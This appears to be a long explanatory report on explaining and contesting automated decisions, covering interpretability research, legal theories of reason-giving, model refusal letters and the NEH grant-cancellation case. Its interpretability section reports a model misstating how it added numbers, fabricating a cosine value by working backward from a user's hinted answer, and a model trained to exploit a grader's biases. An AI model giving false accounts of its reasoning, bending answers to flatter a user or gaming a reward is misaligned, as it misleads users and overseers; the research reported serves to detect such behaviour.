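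VERDICT did not lose accuracy in these tests. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, it had an F1 score of 0.828 using GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.776 for the best system that relied on a language model alone. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken matches. But the patient records were synthetic, and real medical files are messier.

VERDICT disagreed with the reference answers in 59 of the 363 cases, and the researchers traced each one:

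| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information filled in differently from the reference answers | 31 |
| Reference answers that used a broader standard than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Language model misread the text | 10 |
| System enforced conditions that a patient's record cannot settle | 3 |
| Trial description was incomplete | 1 |

Only ten of these were reading errors. The largest group came from deciding what a gap in the record means, which is a policy question. An agency has to decide whether a file that does not mention an illness counts as evidence that there is none. VERDICT at least requires the agency to write down its answer and apply it to everyone. Ordinary systems followed such a policy in only 71% to 81% of cases, even when the researchers applied it to each condition for them.

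The final prose still needs checking, because a language model writes it and could misstate the derivation. Rules that call for judgement are harder to handle. The solver can treat "good reason for missing the appointment" as a condition that is either true or false, but a language model would still have to decide which. The caseworker's note could influence that decision without appearing in the derivation, so the agency would need to apply the same rerun test to that step.

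## What examining the model's internals adds for one decision

The 400 reruns in the benefit case suggest that the caseworker's note makes rejection more likely, but they don't show how. The model may treat the word "difficult" as a sign that the claimant had no good reason to miss her appointment, or the note may affect the decision in some way nobody has thought to test. Researchers can now trace part of what happens inside a language model as it produces one output, and they sometimes find influences that the stated reasons leave out. But the work is slow and incomplete, and most agencies can't do it because they don't have the model's weights.

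### Building an attribution graph

The best-known method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one word of output. Anthropic presented it in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

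Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The method has five steps:

1. The researchers replace the model's artificial neurons with "features". A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second network to reproduce the neurons' output from parts that often match a concept a person can name, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once.
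2. They correct the replacement for this prompt. The features never reproduce the neurons exactly, so the researchers add the differences as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how much each word draws on earlier words, and hold them fixed.
3. They trace the influence of each active feature on later features and on the output.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the parts that contribute most to the output, and group and label related features by hand.
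5. They test the graph by changing features in the original model.

For step 3, the influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

*Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ*

where *aₛ* is how strongly *s* is active on this prompt and *wₛₜ* is the strength of the connection between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these influences simply add up.

The graph for the Dallas prompt had a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with something like a memorised answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

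This is good evidence that the model used the Texas step, because the researchers changed the original model and its answer changed as the graph predicted. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final output because, they explain, their way of intervening guarantees that certain effects on intermediate features will match the graph.

### A correct sum with a false explanation

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the total at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

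The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the "95" in this longer conversation and found the same two calculations, so the description was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text and learned to add through a separate process.

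It hardly matters to the benefit claimant how the model adds up her payslips, because anyone can check the total. A false account of the model's reasoning is more serious for a question such as whether she had a good reason to miss an appointment, which no one can check by arithmetic.

In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote down 0.8 as if it had. The graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the suggested answer. Tests with planted hints, described earlier, can show that a hint changed an answer. The graph also showed how the hint entered the calculation, but not why the model used it at all. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an investigator with a disputed claim may not have.

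### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues' own rough estimate is that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did. Many of the examples are short prompts with a clear answer, so the rate for a benefit file could well be lower.

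Part of the loss comes from the replacement network. In a small test model with 18 layers, the best replacement picked the same next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts. This was a fairly demanding test because the researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The corrections in step 2 make the replacement's output match the original's on the prompt under study, but the two networks could still reach that output in different ways.

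Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Graphs for benefit files would be much larger. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features for each token. The doctor's letter, cut to 6,000 characters, is roughly 1,500 tokens, so it alone would activate about 150,000 features.

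Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph leaves out what matters most to the claimant. It can show that information moved from the caseworker's note to the recommendation, but not why the model used the note. If the model neglected a letter that supported her, the graph would not explain why.

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. An agency might spend that much time on one seriously disputed claim, but not on every rejection.

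### Newer methods in 2026

Software can now do some of the labelling. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that respond to the same parts of a prompt and push the output in the same direction. One language model writes a label for each group, and another uses the label to predict how the group behaves. On questions about state capitals, predictions from the automatic labels had an average correlation of 0.774 with the groups' actual responses to the prompt, compared with 0.779 for human labels. For the groups' effects on the output, the average correlation was 0.812 for automatic labels and 0.648 for human labels.

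ADAG also works directly on a model's own neurons, so it doesn't require training millions of features first. But its main tests used short questions and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to a model that takes in images as well as text, but human experts still had to work out the final diagram.

A different approach turns a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a particular input, into ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe the activations and another to reconstruct them from the description. Training minimises the error

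*L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²*

where *h* is the activations, *V* produces the description and *R* turns it back into numbers. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used this method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly identified the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but when the researchers changed this to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Here, looking inside the model suggested an explanation that ordinary checks could then confirm.

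The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. When they edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the change back into the model, the rhyme changed only about half the time.

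Other researchers have adapted attribution graphs to questions about individual cases. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected sentences of a model's written reasoning and compares the result with what those sentences claim. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies answers based on retrieved documents, as in the benefit case. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs than unfaithful ones, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate from a graph's shape whether an answer is faithful. An agency could use such a score to choose which recommendations to review again, but the score would not explain them.

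### Testing whether the model used a protected characteristic

Suppose the claimant suspects that her nationality counted against her. Her file does not state it, but her name, a former employer's address and some of her phrasing suggest it. Changing only her name and rerunning the model would leave the other clues in place. An analyst with access to the model's internals could instead look for a representation of her nationality and suppress it without changing the file.

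The analyst would have to establish three separate things:

| Finding | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model represented her nationality | A description of its activations | Whether this affected the recommendation |
| The representation fed into the recommendation | An attribution graph | Whether the original model works as the graph suggests |
| Suppressing it changed the recommendation | An experiment on the original model | Whether this also removed something relevant, such as her need for an interpreter |

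The first finding is weak evidence on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions pick up traits such as gender and occupation when a model can infer them from the text, and a model may need to represent a claimant's gender just to write "her" correctly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) presents a way to find out where such a representation came from, by tracing what raised the score of a linear probe (a simple formula that detects a concept in the activations) on one prompt. This could show whether the claimant's name or address suggested her nationality, but not what the model then did with that information.

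Even a weak path in the graph may matter. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader, which supposedly gave higher marks to recipes containing chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features connected with the grader's biases contributed less to this answer than other paths did, but strongly suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". So a small contribution from nationality would not show that it was harmless. However, the researchers pushed the features to negative values, so the test doesn't prove that the answer would have changed if the features had merely been absent.

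The analyst can check a graph by comparing its predictions with an experiment. Suppose the agency's prompt asks for the recommendation first, so the reply begins with either "reject" or "accept". The chance of "reject" is then

*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)*

where *d* is the model's score for "reject" minus its score for "accept". Anyone who can see these scores can calculate the chance from one run instead of estimating it from 200. In this invented example, *d* is 0.49 with the caseworker's note in the file, which gives 62%. The graph attributes 0.80 of the score to features that the note activated. Without them, *d* should be −0.31 and the chance of rejection 42%. The analyst sets those features to zero in the original model and gets 48%. The graph predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, but the actual fall was 14.

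*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its predictions match the effects of experiments within a stated tolerance. This graph would pass with a tolerance of ten points and fail with a tolerance of five. The model must also have been trained to handle the kind of altered state the experiment creates, because otherwise a strange output may just be a reaction to unfamiliar conditions.

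Ordinary models have not had such training, which is a reason to prefer a plain rerun where possible. Many files contain no caseworker's note, so deleting the note gives the model a normal input. The rerun is therefore better evidence of whether the note mattered, but the internal experiment is more useful for learning how it mattered, or for testing a characteristic that no one can delete from the file.

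The calculation also becomes much harder if the model reasons at length before making a recommendation. The note may have changed an early sentence in that reasoning, which then led to the rejection. A graph usually explains one word, so the analyst would have to trace many words.

### Access to the weights

An agency that rents a commercial model can only send prompts and get text back, so it can't trace or suppress features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building attribution graphs of open-weights models, which anyone can download. An agency that runs such a model itself could use the software, but this would not help it explain a recommendation from someone else's closed model, because the two models may reach the same answer in different ways.

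For a closed model, the provider would have to do the analysis or give an independent expert access. The agency can require this in its contract, but the analysis is possible only if the decision record and the exact version of the model still exist.

### Why a causal trace is not yet a legal reason

A trace might show that certain features raised the score for "reject". A legal reason connects a fact about the claimant with a rule, for example that she missed an appointment without good reason. Even a very clear trace doesn't establish that the rule applied.

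In one medical example, Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. It had internally represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis. The experiment shows that the first suggestion depended on the model's representation of preeclampsia, but a doctor still has to judge whether preeclampsia was reasonable to suspect.

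A graph would also make a poor explanation for the person affected. The Court of Justice has held that a complex formula is not intelligible enough, and thousands of connections between features would be no easier to follow. Someone would have to translate them into words, and the features' labels are also interpretations. A more realistic use is to challenge a reason already given. If the rejection letter mentions only the missed appointment, but suppressing the model's representation of her nationality repeatedly reverses the recommendation, the letter leaves out something important.

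### Whether courts could review the reasoning itself

The legal scholar Caputo thinks such evidence could eventually change how courts supervise government (*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). American judges often lack the expertise to assess an agency's technical conclusions, so they examine its records, procedures and stated reasons. This holds officials to what they wrote, which may not reflect how they decided.

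Caputo calls human minds the "true black boxes" because nobody can directly inspect an official's reasoning, whereas researchers can inspect and alter a neural network. If their methods become reliable, a court might learn whether a system relied only on legally relevant considerations, or whether it considered an objection from a member of the public. Judges would check that qualified people had done the analysis properly, as they do with scientific evidence, without reading the graphs themselves. Some of the paperwork that now substitutes for reviewing the substance of a decision could then become unnecessary.

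He presents this as speculative, separate from the reforms he thinks agencies could adopt now, and accepts that current techniques give limited insight into large models. The hardest part is showing that a model used only permitted considerations, because that requires a nearly complete account of the computation, whereas one confirmed path is enough to show that it used a forbidden one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their methods found no problem, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed one. A provider's assurance that it looked for nationality and found nothing deserves similar caution.

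An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debates about constitutional law, argues that an agency should explain decisions made with AI as it would any other decision, and that no new standard of explanation is needed. The agency then stays fully responsible for the result, and people can question it in ordinary language. On this view, a demand for algorithmic transparency misses the purpose of giving reasons.

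### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues make a related argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They support a right to an explanation but object to requiring that it expose a system's inner workings. An official explains a decision by citing facts, beliefs and aims, not the processes in her brain, and she may be mistaken about what moved her. Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding more of software is a double standard. They criticise a British parliamentary committee that was willing to delay neural networks in high-stakes uses until the systems could fully explain their decisions. They argue that the delay could keep out a better system while people are still held to a lower standard.

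Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines in some situations. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. One could say the aircraft's software "believed" the nose was too high, so it pushed the nose down. That explanation misses the design fault, the software's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Engineers can examine and change a design in a way that nobody can with a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for what their machines do.

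They also doubt that every neural network can be explained in terms of reasons. A network might classify an image using a product of powers and roots of pixel values that matches no human concept. Researchers who build attribution graphs partly address this by looking for features that people can name, but the graphs' error nodes contain whatever those features fail to capture.

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Caputo now argues that they can, and the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku give him some support, since no one could swap Texas for California in an official's head as the researchers did in the model. Zerilli and colleagues' objection remains convincing for an ordinary rejection letter, because a claimant needs reasons she can check and answer, but it is weaker once a rerun has pointed to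 a forbidden influence. Our inability to inspect an official's brain is a poor excuse for refusing to inspect a model. However, a duty to trace every decision would require what the researchers managed for only about a quarter of their prompts.

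## Writing the explanation for the person affected

The lender now knows which entries in the applicant's file lowered her score to 530 and which changes would have raised it to 600. It still has to put this into a letter that she can understand, check against her own papers and use to dispute the refusal.

### Planning ahead and disputing a mistake

If the lender's data are right, the applicant will want to know how to get a loan later, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks the refusal is a mistake, she will want grounds for overturning it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that research on explanations has concentrated on recourse, which assumes that the refusal was correct. They name three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

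- A recorded fact is wrong, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The lender overlooked a fact that would have outweighed the others.
- Models with equally good support disagree about the applicant.

The letter can list the facts the lender used so that she can check them for errors, and it can invite her to send any that are missing. She cannot test other models herself, so whoever reviews her case would have to test them.

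A counterfactual alone is an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data (Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). Suppose the lender recorded eight months in her job when the true figure was two years and eight months. Correcting this would raise her score only to 540, which is still too low, so a letter that gave just the smallest change that would get her the loan, removing the missed payment, would not mention her job. Yet with the right figure on file, paying off some of her debt would also be enough. She can discover this only if the letter states how long the lender recorded her as having been in her job.

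Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. The lender could offer this on a web page, where she could enter how long she has actually been in the job and see the result.

### A letter for the loan applicant

This invented letter uses the scores computed earlier.

> Dear Ms Berger,
>
> We have refused your application of November 23, 2026 for a loan of €8,000. Our software made this decision, and nobody at the bank reviewed it.
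>
> The software gave you a score of 530. We lend to people who score at least 600, because too many loans below that score go unpaid. The software used these facts about you:
>
> - one missed credit card payment, in June 2026 (from the credit agency)
> - debts of €14,000 (from the credit agency)
> - eight months in your current job (from your application)
> - an income of €2,300 a month (from your application).
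>
> The missed payment and your debts were the main reasons for your low score. Your short time in your job mattered less.
>
> Please check these facts and tell us if any are wrong. If you did not miss the payment, please send us a bank statement if you have one. Without the missed payment you would have scored 600, and we would have approved the loan.
>
> If the facts are right, you would have scored 600 with debts of €9,000 and two years and eight months in your job. Neither change alone would have been enough. We may change our software or the score we require, so we cannot promise you a loan if you make these changes.
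>
> You can ask our credit review team to explain the decision, hear your side and decide again, by calling 555 0100 or writing to us by January 29, 2027. A member of staff will look at your whole application, including anything you add, and can approve the loan. We will answer within 14 days. If you still disagree, you can complain to the ombudsman or the data protection authority, or go to court. We will keep the full record of this decision until December 31, 2028.

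The letter reports whole outcomes and leaves out points because the gains from separate changes don't add up. It mentions the missed payment next to the request to check the facts because she can correct the entry if it is false but can't undo a payment she really missed.

The paragraph about the review is as important as the reasons. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people also need access to evidence, somewhere to take a dispute, clear standards and effective remedies. It counts a formal review as a failure if the standards are unrealistic or there is no remedy. The letter therefore specifies what the reviewer will look at and can change. That paragraph is false if, in practice, staff confirm whatever the software decided.

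The letter should also point to more detail. *Task 6*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends putting the most relevant information first and the rest in further layers, so that people are not overloaded. The next layer could be a page listing every fact the model used and every change the lender tested. The ICO also wants people to be able to discuss the decision with a competent human being, so the lender needs staff who understand more about it than the letter contains.

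### Two letters to avoid

A lender worried about complaints might send this instead:

> We assessed your application using advanced technology and information from a range of sources. Unfortunately, you did not meet our lending criteria on this occasion. Maintaining a good credit history may improve your chances in future.

Every sentence may be true, but the applicant can't use any of them. If the missed payment was someone else's, she can't tell. The advice could apply to anyone. She also doesn't know whether a person looked at her application or whom to contact.

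The trouble with the letter is that a refused applicant can't check "a range of sources", not that it is short. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is explanation enough. That description is also short, but the driver can check it.

A lender that has just bought explanation software might make the opposite mistake:

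> Score: 530. Baseline: 640. Contributions (SHAP): missed payment −55, debt −45, length of employment −10.

The arithmetic is right, and this version at least names the reasons. But it doesn't give the date of the missed payment or the size of the debt, so she still can't compare the lender's data with her own. She also can't tell whose score the 640 is. And this version could discourage her from a dispute she would win, because the missed payment's share of 55 understates what she would gain by correcting a false entry.

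Specialists also struggle with this kind of output. Górski describes research in which lawyers saw texts with highlights on the passages that most influenced a model. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of the highlights.

### Advice the applicant can follow

Many lenders build their refusal letters from the inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows that these letters can give people reasons without giving them a way to improve their result. In one example from a lending dataset, a model refused someone credit, and none of the four inputs with the highest SHAP scores offered a way to get approved. They included age, which nobody can change, and the share of available credit in use, which the person could have changed without affecting the decision. The only two inputs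 that could have changed the decision, monthly income and having several credit lines, were not among the four.

Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each input by how often a change to it alone would succeed:

*responsiveness = changes to the input that lead to approval / all changes to it that the person could make*

In one worked example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would lead to approval, but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would also lead to approval, so the guarantor scores 1, while age scores 0.

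In the loan case, if the best the applicant could manage were €9,000 for her debts and two years and eight months for her time in the job, both factors would score zero, because neither change is enough on its own. Zeros for every factor can mean that nothing she does will help or, as here, that she has to make two changes together. The lender needs to find out which is true before it writes to her.

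Cheon and colleagues suggest that when applicants could do nothing to get approved, the lender could withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator. This would spare applicants useless advice, but it could hide their best grounds for a challenge. In one of the paper's examples, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. A refused 62-year-old can't change their age but could sue the lender for age discrimination. The refusal letter should give such a reason and say that the applicant could have done nothing to change the result.

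Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people who learn their targets from a counterfactual may still not know how to reach them. Two more years in the job will also make the applicant two years older. If the model uses her age, the lender should raise both figures in its test before it prints the result.

### Whether people need a justification instead

Almost everything in the letter explains how the lender reached its decision, and only the clause about unpaid loans gives a justification. Some scholars think letters should mainly justify the decision.

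In *Explanation and justification*, Hadfield argues that most people want to know whether a decision about them was fair, followed the rules and depended on legitimate considerations, and are not interested in the mathematics behind it. A lender could validly justify a refusal by saying "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you," but not by citing the applicant's race or saying that the loan officer had staked the application in a poker game and lost.

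Górski makes a similar case for credit scoring. He argues that a bank shouldn't justify refusing credit only by citing an outside company's score, just as a judge can't justify a ruling only by reporting what an expert concluded. He wants the bank to set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them.

This is a strong objection to the list of weights. But a justification alone is not enough, because Hadfield's examples of invalid reasons are all facts about how the lender decided. A loan officer who had gambled away the application could still tell the applicant that the loan was unprofitable. Hadfield partly allows for this by accepting that causes matter where a rule depends on them. Rules against discrimination do, so nobody can confirm that a refusal was justified without finding out what caused it.

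Górski concedes that a judge's written reasons may leave out the biases and intuitions behind a ruling. He takes this as evidence that reaching a decision and justifying it are separate activities. Such omissions are a greater risk for a refused applicant, who may have only the letter, than for the parties to a court case, who have usually heard the evidence and can often appeal to another court.

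People can also easily find reasons for a decision after it has been made. At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Boris Babic of the University of Toronto imagined a court clerk who attributes a judge's refusal of parole to the prisoner's orange shirt. Babic was criticising after-the-fact methods such as LIME, but his objection applies equally to an official who receives a recommendation to reject a claim and then searches the rulebook for a provision to support it.

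### Checking a letter against the law

Software can check whether a stated reason supports a decision under the rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) tested this on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translated the programme's regulations and the agency's explanations into formal conditions, and a solver checked whether the two were consistent.

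In one case, an agency ended a person's benefits because their gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The appeal record listed earnings of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The explanation was judged adequate, but those figures belong in the letter itself, because a claimant who sees only that income "exceeds the limit" can't tell whether the agency counted a payment twice.

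Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used 50 cases and made a faulty copy of each by reversing the outcome. In the copy of this case, the agency granted benefits because income was too high. The system classified about 98% correctly, but the reversed outcomes were glaring contradictions, and real defective letters are likely to have subtler faults. The check also can't detect a false account of how the agency decided. If the recommendation had depended on the caseworker's note that the claimant was "difficult", a letter citing only the missed appointment could still pass.

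### What this means for the letter

The letter should include both the explanation and the justification, and keep them separate. For the loan, the lender explains that the missed payment and the debts lowered the score, and justifies the cut-off by citing how many loans with scores below it went unpaid. Rerun tests support the explanation, but the lender's repayment records have to support the justification.

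The explanation doesn't have to defend the whole scoring scheme to every applicant. Huang and Grote argue that establishing a model's reliability is work for experts, and that the public is entitled to assurance that they have done it. Legal scholars Gillis and Simons say the form of an explanation should depend on "who is justifying what to whom". A regulator may need the lender's full validation study, while the applicant needs a sentence about it and a way to find out more.

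Explanations are harder to write when the explanation and the justification conflict. In the late benefit claim, for example, the missed deadline justified rejection, but the model recommended it because of a stranger's payslip. A letter that cited only the deadline would be legally correct, but the payslip would stay in the claimant's file and could affect her next claim. The agency should tell her that the claim was late, that its software had also relied on a payslip that was not hers, and that it has removed the payslip. If the legal ground requires judgement, such as whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment, the agency should also have another official decide the claim again without seeing the model's recommendation.

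Official guidance can blur this distinction. The ICO's *Task 4* tells staff to check whether the correlations behind a model's output make sense for the person concerned. In its example, a model rejects a job candidate because long periods of unemployment tend to go with poor performance, although she spent those years caring for her family. This check is good advice, but the guidance also asks staff to pick out the correlations they consider legitimate and build their reasoning on those. An employer could follow it by leaving the career gap out of the letter and citing her thin references instead, even though the gap led to the rejection. If staff find that a decisive reason doesn't apply to someone, they should reconsider the decision before they write the letter.

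### How readers respond to explanations

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared two ways of explaining why software had classified a product review as genuine or fake. The first was a short written explanation. For a review marked as fake, the explanation was that the writer had described the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. The second coloured the words that had most influenced a classifier.

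Each of the study's 166 participants saw both explanations for six reviews and rated which was better, on a scale from −2 (word colouring much better) to +2 (written account much better). The effect size, *d*, is roughly the average rating divided by how much the ratings varied, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

| Measure | Average rating | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to understand | 1.31 | 1.29 |
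| More satisfying | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| More trust in the system's decision | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| More help in deciding | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| More persuasive | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

People clearly preferred the written account, but the six rows of the table overlap in what they measure. Answers about satisfaction and understanding had a correlation of about 0.99, so participants were probably giving one overall verdict several times. Some asked for both formats together, and a few found the coloured words quicker to use.

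Participants' comments suggest why they liked the written account. They wanted an explanation to make sense of the software's procedure, which Naveed and colleagues call "model-fit", and to point to features of the review that they could judge for themselves, which the paper calls "world-fit". The loan letter needs both. The statement that the applicant would have scored 600 without the missed payment in June 2026 describes how the model behaves, and she can look up whether she missed that payment.

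Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then prompted ChatGPT to classify each review and explain the result in similar terms. They designed the prompt to match readers' reasoning and did not test whether the explanations reflected how ChatGPT reached its classifications. ChatGPT also classified every review in the test correctly, so more trust was appropriate, but the study could not test whether people would reject an equally fluent explanation of a mistake.

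The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues described earlier gives reason to worry about this, because charts of Shapley shares made reviewers more confident but no more accurate. Those reviewers were checking a model's work, though, and an applicant who knows her own finances may be better at noticing a false entry. Naveed and colleagues measured opinions, so their study doesn't show whether clearer explanations lead people to find more errors or win more disputes. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) noted that little research had tested which counterfactuals help the people who receive them.

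A lender can test its letters before sending them. It could give volunteers an invented applicant's papers, including bank statements showing she never missed a payment, and a refusal letter based on a false record of a missed payment. Half would get the current letter and half the new one, and the lender would count how many found the mistake and knew how to report it. If 30% succeed with the current letter and the lender hopes for 45% with the new one, it needs about 160 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A third group should get a letter with no mistake in it, to check that the new wording doesn't just make people dispute everything.

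## How courts and agencies use the records

A clear letter may be all a refused applicant needs. If she disputes the decision, though, someone with the power to change it, such as a judge, a tribunal or a senior official, has to check the letter against the record. The reviewer follows much the same steps each time: get the record, see whether it is complete, find the error, work out whether it mattered and choose a remedy.

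In May 2026, a US court decided a case about grants that officials had cancelled with the help of ChatGPT, and the judge did not have to find out how ChatGPT worked.

### One question about 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders received letters cancelling awards totaling over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual writers sued in the Southern District of New York. Judge McMahon recounts in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a senior official with about two decades at the agency could recall only "a couple" of earlier cancellations.

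President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), so NEH staff rated recent grants high, medium, low or "N/A" for their links with DEI and similar subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

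Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave it each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then briefly explaining. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, published a list of the court exhibits (ACLS, 2026). The list gives the number of descriptions as 1,162 and includes another instruction, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

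Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". The opinion quotes dozens, including these:

| Grant | Answer | ChatGPT's reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Digitising tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | Shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes | The industry influenced city officials |
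| Restoring the oldest building in Albany | Yes | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | Yes | The event affected Black civil rights |
| War-themed reading groups for veterans and others in West Texas | No | The project "focuses on veterans" |

Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On April 1 McDonald replied that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

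The letters told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that it was redirecting money to the president's agenda. They did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so nobody could learn from them why one grant was canceled and another was kept.

### Getting the whole record

An agency defending a decision in a US court normally hands over an "administrative record" of what it considered. In a case about National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, the government at first produced 27 documents and said they were the complete record. All of them came from the NEH, and none showed who had chosen the grants, by what criteria or from what information.

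A reviewer can notice a gap like this without knowing what is missing. About 40 grants from the Biden years had survived and well over a thousand had not, so somebody must have sorted them, but the 27 documents had no record of it. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and let the plaintiffs seek further evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, including the first evidence that keyword searches and ChatGPT had been used. The plaintiffs' lawyers then questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath.

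The new evidence changed the result on one claim. When the court suspended the cancellations on July 25, 2025, in a ruling summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon thought the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority to cancel grants. Once she had the emails and testimony, she ruled for the plaintiffs on that claim.

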